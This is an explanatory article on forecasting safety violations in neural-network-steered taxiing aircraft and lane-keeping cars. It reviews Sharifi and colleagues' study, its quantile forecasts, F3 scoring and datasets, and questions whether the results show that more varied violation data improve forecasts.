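# Collecting large and varied sets of safety violations to train models that forecast them

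## What does a model that forecasts safety violations do, and why might it need past violations?

A forecaster of safety violations predicts whether an autonomous system will break one of its safety requirements in the next few seconds. Researchers have built such models for cars and aircraft in which a neural network does part of the steering. Tests before deployment cannot cover every condition the network will operate in, so the forecaster runs alongside it after deployment. If the forecast is bad enough, the system raises a warning and switches to a safer option, such as an emergency stop or a less efficient component that engineers trust more.

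Most forecasters of this kind learn from recordings of the system at work. A safety violation is a moment or stretch of time in which the system breaks a requirement. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024; journal version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, January 2025), Sharifi, Stocco and Briand trained forecasters for a taxiing aircraft and for a car that keeps its lane. They concluded that for accurate prediction "collecting a large number of diverse safety violations in the dataset is crucial", which means deliberately gathering many varied recordings of the system failing. Engineers can do this in a simulator, where a failure hurts nobody, but realistic simulation uses a lot of computing time.

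### An aircraft that steers by camera

The aviation industry is working on automating taxiing, in which an aircraft rolls along the ground under its own power. Comoglio reported in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (2026) that Airbus UpNext has finished a three-year trial of AI-assisted ground operations, which logged 500 hours on the tarmac.

TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing, handles one part of taxiing, following the centreline. In the system described in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera supplies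 a new image. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), a simulated Cessna 208B rolled at 5 metres a second and the network received one image a second, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. A bad estimate could therefore steer the aircraft for a second, or 5 metres of runway, before the next estimate replaced it.

The network is a learned component. Its behaviour comes from training images, so reading its code won't reveal what it will output on an overcast afternoon. Sharifi and colleagues could not get access to TaxiNet, so they used TinyTaxiNet, a smaller open-source network. Companies that assemble autonomous systems often have limited access too, because they buy the learned component from a supplier and see neither its training data nor its internal weights. They need a forecaster that works from what an outsider can observe.

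Now suppose that the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. To turn this safety requirement into something a model can predict, engineers define a safety metric, a number that they can compute at every moment:

y = |distance from centreline| − 5 m

The value of y is −5 on the centreline, −1.2 at 3.8 metres to either side, and +1 at 6 metres. The aircraft has broken the requirement when y is zero or more. The formula uses the true distance from the centreline, which satellite positioning can supply, rather than the network's camera-based estimate. The forecaster receives both distances, and the difference between them is informative.

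The numbers below are invented. On a cloudy afternoon, the aircraft starts its run 2 metres to one side of the line with its nose 3 degrees off.

| Seconds from now | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (m) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 | | | |
| Network's estimate (m) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | | | |
| Safety metric y (m) | −2.9 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −1.2 | | | |
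| Middle forecast of y (m) | | | | | | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Cautious forecast of y (m) | | | | | | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

The past values of y show the aircraft drifting outward, at first by 0.3 metres a second and lately by 0.5. The network's outputs suggest why: the controller is correcting for an error of 1 metre when the real error is nearly 4. The scenario (the conditions of the run, here the time of day, the cloud cover, and the starting position and heading) may add that errors of this sort tend to persist in such light. In symbols, the forecaster is a function g that takes the last k seconds of the metric y and of the network's outputs o, together with the scenario x, and returns the metric for the next h seconds:

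ŷ(t+1 … t+h) = g(h, y(t−k … t), o(t−k … t), x)

In their main taxiing experiment, Sharifi and colleagues used one-second steps, with k = 9 and h = 3. By their figure, a human needs at least three seconds to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour, so a shorter forecast would come too late.

A forecaster learns from windows, each made up of nine seconds of past data and the three seconds to be predicted. During training, the recording already contains the three "future" seconds, so the training program can compare each forecast with what happened and adjust the model. Windows overlap, so a 200-second run yields 189 of them if a new one starts every second.

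Much earlier work tried instead to detect when the learned component was making a mistake, but a mistake doesn't always lead to a violation. Sharifi and colleagues describe a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. On the runway, an estimate that is 2 metres wrong may be harmless near the centreline but dangerous 4 metres from it. A forecaster can also predict the event itself instead of the metric. *EvoEye* (2026), for instance, presents a driving monitor that predicts whether the car will collide within the next H seconds. This choice affects how much a model can learn from a safe recording. A yes-or-no forecaster gets only the answer "no" from a safe window, whereas a forecaster of y has three numbers to match in every window, safe or not.

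### Why the monitor acts on a high quantile

In the table, the middle forecast peaks at −0.3 and the cautious one at +0.6. Sharifi and colleagues' rule is to warn if the largest forecast value over the three seconds is zero or more. The cautious forecast therefore triggers a warning and the middle one does not, although both are based on the same data.

Both are quantile forecasts, which are values that the metric will stay below with a stated probability. The middle forecast is the 0.5 quantile, or median, so the metric has an even chance of turning out worse. The cautious forecast is the 0.995 quantile, which the metric should exceed one time in 200. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the four models that Sharifi and colleagues compared. This model outputs several quantiles for each future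 step to indicate the likely best and worst cases.

A model learns to produce a given quantile q through a lopsided penalty. If the true value y comes out above the forecast ŷ, the penalty is q × (y − ŷ). If it comes out below, the penalty is (1 − q) × (ŷ − y). At q = 0.995, a forecast that is 1 metre too low costs 0.995 and a forecast that is 1 metre too high costs 0.005, or 199 times less. To see where this pushes the forecast, raise it by a tiny amount. The change saves q per metre whenever the outcome lies above the forecast and costs 1 − q per metre whenever it lies below. Savings and costs balance when

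q × P(outcome above) = (1 − q) × P(outcome below),

and the only solution is P(outcome below) = q. The average penalty is smallest exactly at the quantile.

These forecasts are useful in a safety monitor because they put a known upper limit on the chance of a violation when no alarm sounds. If the 0.995 forecasts are well calibrated and all three are below zero, each second has at most a 0.5% chance of a violation, and the three seconds together have at most a 1.5% chance. The drawback is false alarms. An aircraft that stops for no reason delays flights, which Sharifi and colleagues treat as an inconvenience, while an unpredicted violation can lead to an accident.

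High quantiles also take more data to estimate than the median. Of 200 windows that start out alike, about 100 end above the correct median, which is plenty to locate it, but only about one ends above the correct 0.995 quantile. The cautious forecast that the monitor acts on therefore depends on the rarest outcomes in the recordings. For an aircraft near the centreline, an unusually bad outcome may be a drift from 1 metre to 2, but for one close to the 5-metre limit, it will usually be a violation.

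### Scoring the warnings

For example, two monitors might be tested on 1,000 windows, 90 of which contain a violation in their last three seconds. One monitor acts on a high quantile and the other on the median.

| Monitor | Warnings | Correct warnings | Missed violations | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quantile | 135 | 81 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Median | 60 | 54 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

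Precision (P) is the share of warnings that a real violation follows: 81 of 135 for the cautious monitor. Recall (R) is the share of real violations that the monitor warned of, here 81 of 90. A score that weighted the two equally could not separate these monitors, because one is the mirror image of the other. Sharifi and colleagues therefore use the F3 score,

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R),

which gives recall much more weight. For the cautious monitor this is 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (9 × 0.6 + 0.9) = 5.4 / 6.3, or 0.86. Writing the formula in counts shows how strong the preference is:

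F3 = 10 × correct / (10 × correct + 9 × missed + false alarms)

One missed violation weighs as much as nine false alarms.

Plain accuracy, the share of windows in which the monitor was right, would be a poor substitute. A monitor that never warned would score 91%, because 910 of the 1,000 windows had no violation, yet it would miss every violation. Weiss points out in *Mining with Rarity*, a survey of learning from rare events, that with a 90:10 split, performance on the common class counts nine times as much toward accuracy as performance on the rare one.

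F3 has its own weakness, which is that a monitor can score well without distinguishing between windows if violations are common. A monitor that warns in every window has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of windows that contain a violation. In the example, that share is 9%, so the monitor gets an F3 of 0.50. It would get 0.91 if half the windows contained violations, and 0.09 if one in a hundred did. An F3 of 0.9 can therefore be a strong result on one dataset and a nearly meaningless one on another, so anyone who compares scores across datasets has to know how common violations were in each.

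### Size, count, rate and variety

"More violation data" can mean an increase in any of four measures. Dataset size is the total amount of recorded operation, both safe and unsafe. The violation count is the number of violations in the dataset, and the violation rate is the share of the dataset that contains violations. Variety is the range of violations the dataset covers and the circumstances in which they occur.

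Weiss makes nearly the same distinctions in terms of scarcity. A class that makes up 1% of a dataset has ten examples if the dataset has a thousand entries, but 100,000 if it has ten million. Weiss calls a shortage of examples absolute rarity and a low share relative rarity, and argues that they cause trouble for different reasons. When there are few examples, the pattern is hard to make out at all. A class with a low share may have enough examples, but they are hard to find among the common cases. Weiss also describes variety within a class, which can have one frequent form and several rare ones, called rare cases.

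Suppose we start with 1,000 simulated runs of the aircraft. In 50 of them, it leaves the 5-metre band, always by drifting left in low afternoon sun.

| Dataset | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share of runs | Kinds of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 1 |
| Same number, mixed causes | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5 |
| Ten times as many runs like the first | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 1 |
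| 9,000 safe runs added | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 150 safe runs replaced by failures | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1 |

Only variety changes in the dataset with mixed causes. Variety is the only property that can be changed without changing another. Rate is count divided by size, so changing any one of those three changes at least one of the others. An experimenter who adds violations to a dataset must either let it grow or remove safe recordings, so if forecasts then improve, there are always two possible causes.

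Counts also depend on the unit. If the aircraft spends 60 seconds beyond the 5-metre limit, that is one event, but with three-second forecasts that start every second, it is also 62 windows that contain a violation. Only three of those windows start before the aircraft crosses the limit. In the other 59, the aircraft is already outside it, so predicting a violation takes little skill. A dataset can therefore hold thousands of violating windows but few events, and a monitor can reach high recall over windows while giving early warning of few violations. Rates depend on the unit too, since violations in 5% of runs may occupy far more or far less than 5% of windows.

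The count and rate of violations also depend on the requirement. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports that Boeing wanted its aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Under that rule, the time an aircraft spends between 1.5 and 5 metres out also counts as a violation, so the same recordings contain more total time in violation.

### The argument for collecting violations

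Sharifi and colleagues reach their conclusion in a sentence, after comparing the scores that forecasters got on datasets with different amounts of violation data. They do not lay out the reasoning in steps. A version that would support the advice goes like this:

1. A data-driven forecaster learns only patterns that are present in its data.
2. Violations are rare, so ordinary records of operation hold few of them.
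3. Few examples of violations give poor forecasts of violations.
4. Examples of one kind of violation do not prepare a forecaster for another kind.
5. Therefore developers must deliberately collect many violations, of many kinds.

The first premise comes from the nature of the models. Sharifi and colleagues contrast deep neural networks, which assume little about the structure of a problem and so need large amounts of data, with classical statistical models, which assume more and need less. But the word "only" makes the premise sound more absolute than it is. Weiss points out that no learner could generalise without some bias that goes beyond the evidence, so every forecaster extrapolates somehow. In the taxiing example, the 5-metre limit is a human choice, and the aircraft steers at 5.1 metres much as it does at 4.9. A forecaster trained only on runs that stayed within 4.5 metres might still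 predict that a rising curve will cross the limit, or it might predict that the curve will flatten, because all its training curves turned back. Training on safe runs and testing on unsafe ones would show which it does. The premise also applies less directly to monitors that contain an explicit model of the system. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn a probabilistic model of how a system behaves and use it to compute the risk of a violation. They contrast this with monitors that rely on collected data alone.

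Whether violations are rare depends on the system and the conditions it runs in, and can be checked by counting them. They could be rare for a mature aircraft on a clear day but not for a weak network in a simulator.

Work in other fields generally supports the idea that having few examples harms learning. Weiss cites work with Provost on 26 datasets, in which the rules learned for the rare class were wrong two to three times as often as those for the common class. Noise is part of the explanation. In one of Weiss's illustrations, four mislabelled points make no difference in a region with many examples, while two are enough to stop the learner from identifying a region with few. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* treats a shortage of examples as a problem with the data, best addressed by changing the data rather than the algorithm. Most of this concerns classification, however, and a forecaster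 of y predicts a number that also varies in safe windows. Training the forecaster on 10, then 100, then 1,000 violations of the same kind and plotting the score would test whether it has the same problem, and how many violations are enough to avoid it.

Another of Weiss's drawings illustrates the fourth premise. It shows a rare class with five separate forms, one of them fairly common. The learner finds the common form, roughly guesses three of the others and misses the fifth, and more examples of the common form would not have helped it learn the rest. Similarly, a forecaster might be trained on a thousand leftward drifts in low sun and then applied to an aircraft that follows a phantom line parallel to the real one, as TinyTaxiNet did in many of the simulated runs. The two failures might look different in the data, with y climbing steadily during a drift and levelling off when the aircraft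 follows a phantom line. Or the last few seconds before the limit might look similar whatever the cause, and then training on drifts would prepare the forecaster reasonably well for the other failure. Training on one kind of failure and scoring on another, with size, count and rate held constant, would test which is true.

So all four premises are at least partly empirical. Even if they are all true, developers "must" collect violations only if nothing else can replace them, such as near misses, artificial examples or knowledge of how the aircraft moves. "Crucial" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no accurate forecaster is possible without many varied violations, which one good forecaster trained on a handful would refute. If it means that accuracy tends to rise with the number and variety of violations, the evidence to look for is a trend, and a single exception proves little. Sharifi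 and colleagues don't settle how many violations are needed. They plan to investigate whether a smaller dataset would suffice if the search for violations targeted the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

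## What did the aircraft-taxiing and lane-keeping studies find?

Sharifi and colleagues tested four forecasters on three datasets. Two come from the same simulated taxi runs, scored once on the aircraft's distance from the centreline and once on its heading. The third comes from a simulated car that keeps its lane. The Temporal Fusion Transformer gave the best warnings on all three, with best F3 scores of 0.994 for distance, 0.785 for heading and 0.927 for lane keeping. Sharifi and colleagues compared these results and concluded that many diverse violations are crucial for training.

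### The taxiing runs

TinyTaxiNet steered the aircraft in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator that pilots also train on. Four conditions defined a scenario: the period of the day, cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting distance and heading relative to the centreline. The weather stayed the same throughout a run.

Each run simulated about 200 seconds of taxiing, and realistic simulation takes a lot of computation, so Sharifi and colleagues had to choose their scenarios carefully. A grid with ten values for each of the four conditions would need 10,000 runs and would still try only ten starting headings. Purely random scenarios leave gaps. If the range of starting headings is divided into 1,996 equal slices and 1,996 headings are drawn at random, about 37% of the slices will stay empty, because each slice has a (1 − 1/1,996)^1,996, or roughly 1/e, chance of being missed.

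Latin hypercube sampling avoids those gaps. Suppose the budget is four runs, the starting distance can be anything from 0 to 8 metres and the starting heading anything from 0 to 8 degrees. The method has three steps:

1. Cut each range into four equal slices: 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8.
2. Draw one random value inside each slice, which gives four distances and four headings.
3. Shuffle the headings and pair them with the distances.

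The result might be 1.3 m with 5.1°, 2.6 m with 0.4°, 5.9 m with 7.2° and 6.5 m with 3.8°. Every slice of both ranges appears exactly once. A third or fourth condition would get its own four slices and shuffle, and the number of runs would stay at four. But this guarantees coverage of each condition only separately, so a particular combination, such as a large starting distance with a bad heading under heavy cloud, may never appear.

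Sharifi and colleagues drew 1,996 scenarios in this way and ran each one until the aircraft reached its destination on the runway, for a total of about 111 hours of taxiing. For every second, they recorded the network's estimates of distance and heading along with the true values.

They then scored the recordings against the 5-metre distance limit and a second requirement, that the aircraft's nose stay within 5 degrees of the line's direction. The second safety metric has the same form as the first. It is the absolute value of the true heading angle, minus 5 degrees. Some runs began with the nose between 7.5 and 10 degrees off, so the aircraft broke the heading requirement from the start.

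The aircraft violated the distance requirement in 52% of scenarios and the heading requirement in 21.9%. Sharifi and colleagues attribute the difference to TinyTaxiNet's phantom line, which ran parallel to the real one and more than 5 metres from it. An aircraft on the phantom line points straight down the runway, so it can meet the heading requirement while violating the distance requirement for the entire run.

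### The lane-keeping laps

The car's learned component was Dave-2, a neural network design from NVIDIA that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle. Its training images came from a human driver. Stocco and colleagues had recorded the car in the Udacity driving simulator for an earlier study of ThirdEye, a method that predicts failures from the parts of the image the network attends to. The car drove 31 laps, one in clear weather and ten each in fog, rain and snow, with the intensity rising in steps of 10%.

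In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, Sharifi (2024) explains how the 31 laps became a dataset. Whenever the car drove off the track, the simulator put it back at the next waypoint, which left a jump in the recording. The researchers cut the laps at those jumps into pieces lasting from 5 seconds to more than 100. They threw out pieces shorter than 15 seconds, which were too short to train and test on, and divided the long ones. A very short piece usually means the car left the track again soon after a reset, so throwing these pieces out probably removed some violations too.

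The remaining 175 episodes averaged 17.5 seconds each, for a total of about 51 minutes of driving, or roughly 0.8% of the amount of taxiing data. The car again had to stay within 5 metres, this time of the centre of the track. At that limit, it was less than half a metre from the edge. It violated the requirement in 59 episodes (33.7%).

### Four forecasters

The researchers took all four forecasters from GluonTS, an open library of forecasting models. They wanted models that train jointly on all the recordings, give a range of outcomes instead of a single number, and accept both fixed inputs, such as cloud cover, and inputs that change every second. Three of the four meet all these conditions.

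The **Temporal Fusion Transformer** uses recurrent layers, which process the past second by second, to capture short-term patterns, and attention, which can weigh any earlier second directly, to capture longer ones. *VAEneu* (2024), a paper on a rival forecaster, lists the other main parts. One encodes the fixed conditions and uses them to adjust how the model treats the changing inputs, another selects the relevant inputs at each step, and gates let the model bypass parts it doesn't need. For the taxiing aircraft, the model could in principle learn to treat the same drift differently under heavy cloud.

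*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) introduced a recurrent network of the same name for problems such as retail demand, where a company has sales histories for many related products. The network predicts a probability distribution for the next second, then treats its own forecast as if it had happened and predicts the second after that, so an early error feeds into the later forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the network assumes each distribution has a standard shape, such as Student's t. In the taxiing and driving studies, DeepAR received the scenario and the past safety metric but not the learned component's outputs, because its design has no input for them. The researchers included it as a strong baseline that industry uses widely.

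**MQCNN** is a multi-quantile forecaster built on a convolutional neural network. The network slides small filters along the recording, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as three seconds of steady drift. A decoder then turns the filters' output into several quantiles for every future second. An older version used a recurrent network instead of the filters.

**Seq2Seq** is the simplest of the four models. Its convolutional encoder summarises the past, and an ordinary layered network turns the summary into forecasts. Like MQCNN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, it produces the whole three-second forecast in a single pass.

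### How the researchers trained and tested them

The researchers split each dataset by time, with the first 70% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. The violation rates of 52%, 21.9% and 33.7% describe each scenario's test set, not the training data. This implies that the researchers split every run this way, training the forecasters on its beginning and testing them on its end.

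The lane-keeping forecasts also covered three seconds, but they used only the previous three seconds of data, compared with nine in the main taxiing experiment. Using an input three times as long as the forecast, as that taxiing experiment did, is common in forecasting research.

For each forecaster and dataset, the researchers tried different settings, such as the learning rate and network size, and trained each combination five times. They then retrained the best version on the training and tuning data together and scored it on the test data. They did this 30 times because training starts from random values, so the results vary slightly. The whole study took more than 7,500 hours of graphics-processor time over 42 days.

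The scores below are averages over the 30 repetitions. Every repetition used the same recordings, so the narrow confidence intervals reflect random variation in training but not in which violations ended up in the test set. The choice of test violations could matter more on the lane-keeping data. The transformer's highest recall there is 0.985 ± 0.002, but two more missed violations would lower it by 0.013.

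### How far off the forecasts were

The first measure, q-Risk, scores the predicted values of the safety metric before anyone turns them into warnings. It adds up the lopsided penalty that trains a quantile forecast, over every forecast second in every test window, and divides by the total size of the metric:

q-Risk = 2 × (sum of penalties at quantile q) / (sum of |y|)

At the median, the penalty is half the error, so multiplying by 2 makes q-Risk the total error divided by the total size of the metric. A lower q-Risk is better.

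In the previous section's example, the median forecasts for the drifting aircraft were −0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 metres. If the metric turned out to be −0.7, −0.3 and +0.1, the errors would add up to 0.7 and the sizes of the true values to 1.1, so q-Risk at the median would be 0.64. The cautious forecasts, made at the 0.995 quantile, were −0.5, +0.1 and +0.6, which would be too high by a total of 1.1 metres. Overestimates at that quantile are weighted by only 0.005, so q-Risk would be 0.01. The cautious forecasts would get the lower q-Risk despite being further from the truth, so q-Risk values are comparable only at the same quantile. Comparisons between datasets are also only rough, because each dataset has its own denominator.

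| Forecaster | Distance, q = 0.5 | Distance, q = 0.995 | Heading, q = 0.5 | Heading, q = 0.995 | Lane, q = 0.5 | Lane, q = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.379 | 0.049 | 0.226 | 0.023 |
| DeepAR | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.732 | 0.086 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| MQCNN | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.705 | 0.180 | 0.214 | 0.028 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.841 | 0.330 | 0.222 | 0.045 |

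On the taxiing data, the transformer had the lowest error at all seven measured quantiles, except for a tie with DeepAR at the 0.005 quantile for heading. Its median forecasts of distance were off by 1.2% of the average size of the metric, compared with 38% for heading. For distance, DeepAR did well at the extreme quantiles but had the highest error of any model at the median. Sharifi and colleagues suspect this is because DeepAR forecasts step by step, so errors from the first second carry over into the second and third.

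### How good the warnings were

The researchers then applied their warning rule to the forecasts. The table gives the transformer's results at three quantiles. The published tables don't include the number of violating windows, but it equals the published misses / (1 − recall). For heading at the 0.995 quantile, that is 153.9 / 0.068, or about 2,260.

| | Taxiing, distance | Taxiing, heading | Lane keeping |
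|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,996 scenarios | the same 1,996 | 175 episodes |
| Total recorded time | 111 hours | the same 111 hours | 51 minutes |
| Share of runs with a violation in the test portion | 52% | 21.9% | 33.7% |
| Test windows with a violation (approx.) | 49,000 | 2,300 | 150 |
| Precision at q = 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.804 | 0.880 |
| Precision at q = 0.975 | 0.957 | 0.451 | 0.679 |
| Precision at q = 0.995 | 0.924 | 0.308 | 0.605 |
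| Recall at q = 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.618 | 0.627 |
| Recall at q = 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.857 | 0.949 |
| Recall at q = 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.985 |
| F3 at q = 0.5 | 0.986 | 0.633 | 0.645 |
| F3 at q = 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
| F3 at q = 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.774 | 0.927 |

In the two taxiing datasets, distance violations occurred in a little over twice as many scenarios as heading violations, but in more than twenty times as many test windows. A scenario with a distance violation had dozens of violating windows on average, while one with a heading violation had about five. This fits the phantom-line explanation, because an aircraft that follows the wrong line stays in violation, while one that swings off its heading soon swings back.

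For distance, the transformer's cautious forecasts missed about 17 of 49,000 violating windows and raised about 4,000 false alarms. For heading, they missed 154 of 2,300 and raised about 4,800 false alarms, so roughly seven in ten warnings were wrong. Sharifi and colleagues expected lower precision for heading because fewer moments in that data contain a violation. On the lane-keeping data, the transformer missed about two of 150 violating windows and raised 97 false alarms.

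The benefit of acting on a high quantile is clearest in the two harder datasets. At the median, the transformer missed 38% of the heading violations and 37% of the lane-keeping violations. At the 0.995 quantile, it missed 7% and 1.5%. A forecaster that gives a single best guess usually gives the median, so the researchers conclude that a safety monitor should use a forecaster that predicts a range. For distance and heading, however, F3 peaked slightly below the highest quantile, because the last increase caught only a few more violations and added too many false alarms to justify them.

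The other forecasters trailed the transformer on every dataset:

| Forecaster | F3 for distance, q = 0.995 | F3 for heading, q = 0.995 | F3 for lane keeping, q = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.992 | 0.774 | 0.927 |
| MQCNN | 0.976 | 0.595 | 0.880 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.966 | 0.498 | 0.866 |
| DeepAR | 0.961 | 0.481 | 0.868 |

To check whether these gaps were due to chance in training, the researchers compared the 30 repetitions of one forecaster with the 30 of another. They also computed an effect size, the chance that a random repetition of the first beats a random repetition of the second. For both taxiing requirements, the transformer's effect size against every other forecaster was 1.00 at each quantile from the median up, meaning that practically every repetition of the transformer beat every repetition of the others.

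Monitors with similar F3 scores can make very different errors. For distance, Seq2Seq scored 0.966 and DeepAR 0.961, but Seq2Seq missed about 1,670 violating windows and raised 1,640 false alarms, while DeepAR missed about 10 and raised nearly 20,000. An engineer who cares mainly about missed violations would find DeepAR far safer, but that many false alarms would make it unusable for an airline. Some of them may be due to DeepAR not receiving the network's estimates as input, rather than to its design. Sharifi and colleagues similarly note that a difference of one or two percentage points in F3 between the transformer and its rivals can accompany a hundredfold difference in misses.

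Forecasters with a low q-Risk tended to have high recall, but q-Risk did not predict precision or F3. MQCNN and Seq2Seq, for example, had worse q-Risk than DeepAR for distance at the 0.995 quantile but much better precision. The researchers therefore advise developers to compute precision and F3 before choosing a forecaster, even though q-Risk is available as soon as training ends.

### What changed on the small dataset

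The transformer compared less well with the other models on the lane-keeping data. It fell from first of the four models to last on q-Risk at the median, scoring 0.226 against DeepAR's 0.204. DeepAR was also the most accurate at the three quantiles below the median. The transformer had the lowest error at the three quantiles above the median, although its advantage over MQCNN and Seq2Seq at the 0.995 quantile was not statistically significant.

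Low quantiles matter little for a safety monitor because they describe how well things might go. The transformer still had the best warning scores at the median and above. Its lead over Seq2Seq at the median (0.645 to 0.634) could have been chance, but its leads at higher quantiles were clear.

Sharifi attributes the change to the size of the dataset. The gaps between the best and worst forecasters narrowed, and a shortage of data should affect the transformer most, because image-recognition research has found that transformers need significantly more training data than convolutional networks. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from another field. It is also consistent with *Forecasting*, which reported in 2020 that neural networks in general are hard to scale down and that getting good estimates of uncertainty from only a few time series was an open problem.

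DeepAR's training method helps somewhat when the dataset is small, because it takes many overlapping training windows from each recording. *The DeepCAR Method* (2023) explains that a window can even begin before the recording does, and the program then fills the missing part with zeros. But a hundred overlapping windows from the same few seconds of driving contain much less information than a hundred separate drives.

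The change in ranking on the lane-keeping data may have come from the small amount of data, the shorter lookback or both. The forecasters used three seconds of past data there instead of nine. When the researchers cut the lookback to three seconds on the heading data, without shrinking the dataset, the transformer lost its lead in F3 there too. They concluded that three seconds did not contain enough information for any of the models to forecast heading accurately.

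### Longer windows

The researchers varied the windows on the taxiing data to see how far ahead a forecaster can look and how much of the past it needs. They tried forecasts of 3 and 12 seconds, each with a lookback of one, three or nine times that length. A window's total length is

forecast + (multiple × forecast),

so the shortest was 3 + 3 = 6 seconds and the longest was 12 + 108 = 120 seconds.

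Twelve-second forecasts were generally less accurate than three-second ones. The transformer was best at 3 seconds, except for heading forecasts with the shortest lookback. DeepAR was best at 12 seconds, though its best F3 there was below the transformer's best at 3 seconds. A longer lookback had little effect on q-Risk but tended to improve precision slightly, and the researchers recommend the longest lookback for three-second forecasts if the on-board computer has enough memory. For distance, every forecaster scored above 0.95 in F3 with every window, except Seq2Seq at 12 seconds.

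The studies left out forecasts longer than 12 seconds. Longer windows are more likely to contain a violation, and beyond 12 seconds the test windows became so unbalanced that a comparison with three-second forecasts would have been misleading.

None of this was possible on the lane-keeping data, because the episodes were too short. An average episode lasted 17.5 seconds, so the 80% used for training and tuning came to 14 seconds. If a new window starts every second, 14 seconds hold nine windows of 6 seconds but only three of 12 seconds, the length used in the main taxiing experiment. The same 80% of a 200-second taxi run holds 149 windows of 12 seconds. The longer windows in the taxiing tests, 24 seconds and up, would not fit in an average lane-keeping episode. The researchers therefore used the 6-second window, which left them the most examples to train and test on.

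Window length also affected speed. A warning is useful only if it arrives before the controller issues its next command. As one practical reference, the researchers used 10 milliseconds, a design limit from a competition for self-driving racing cars. The three models that forecast in a single pass took about 2 milliseconds regardless of window length. DeepAR, which repeats its calculation for each future second, took 10 milliseconds for a 12-second forecast with a 36-second lookback, and well over 10 with a longer lookback. Memory was not a problem for any of the models. The transformer used the most, peaking at 700 megabytes, or 17.5% of the memory on NVIDIA's least powerful embedded graphics processor.

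### The conclusion about violations

Sharifi and colleagues write that these results suggest collecting many diverse violations is crucial for high accuracy. They report F3 scores above 0.95 on the distance data, which they describe as having a balanced distribution of violations. The heading data contain fewer violations than the distance data, and the lane-keeping data are much smaller overall. On both, they report that at least one forecaster reached an F3 of 0.77 or more at quantiles above the median.

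The 0.77 is the transformer's F3 score for heading at the 0.95 quantile, its lowest on those two datasets at any quantile above the median. The researchers seem to mean that forecasting still works with fewer violations or less data, but not as well as on the distance data. An earlier draft of the article covered only the distance requirement, and its discussion of the results did not include this advice. The researchers added the advice along with the two other datasets and based it on comparing them with the distance data, although the datasets differ in more than their violations.

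The researchers use "diverse" mainly to mean that the violations come from a wide spread of scenarios. They credit Latin hypercube sampling for the large number of diverse violations in the taxiing data. They also describe the lane-keeping violations as diverse and numerous for such a small dataset, and attribute this to the range of weather in the 31 laps. They did not train a forecaster on a less diverse set for comparison.

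Their section on threats to validity raises several doubts about the study as a whole:

- **Software.** The transformer ran in one machine-learning framework and the other three forecasters in another, because of faults and gaps in the library. The researchers ran DeepAR in both and found negligible differences.
- **Systems and simulators.** Each case study used one learned component and one simulator. Both simulators are in wide use, and TinyTaxiNet estimated distance better than two other available networks, but the researchers call for studies of other aircraft and cars, and of farming and manufacturing machines.
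- **Weather.** Conditions never changed during a run. The researchers consider this reasonable for taxi runs of less than four minutes and laps of less than two.
- **Measurement.** The method needs a safety metric that the system can measure or estimate while it operates.
- **Hardware.** They measured speed on data-centre processors instead of the smaller ones that an aircraft or car would carry.

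They support their statistics by pointing to the 30 repetitions and the confidence intervals, and their choice of scores by noting that q-Risk, precision and recall are widely used. None of the threats they list concerns the comparison between datasets.

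## Do those results show that more, and more varied, violations make forecasts better?

The results do not show this by themselves. The lane-keeping dataset was the smallest of the three and had the fewest violations, yet every forecaster scored higher on it than on the heading data. The scores instead rise with the violation rate, and a higher rate raises precision and F3 even if the forecaster is no better. Sharifi and colleagues also never changed how varied the violations were, and they wrote only that the results suggest their conclusion. The calculations below are not in their article but use its published counts and scores.

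### The smallest dataset did not get the lowest score

All four forecasters were tested on the same windows, so the number of violating windows, worked out as before from misses and recall, should match across them, and it does. For lane keeping, each gives 149. For heading, they give 2,269 to 2,272. For distance, recall is so close to 1 that rounding makes the result imprecise, but the median forecasts give between 48,400 and 49,100. False alarms provide a check. DeepAR's cautious distance forecasts raised 19,859 false alarms at a precision of 0.712, which implies 19,859 × 0.712 / 0.288, or about 49,100, correct warnings. They missed only ten windows, so the total is also about 49,100.

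| | Distance | Lane keeping | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's best F3 | 0.994 | 0.927 | 0.785 |
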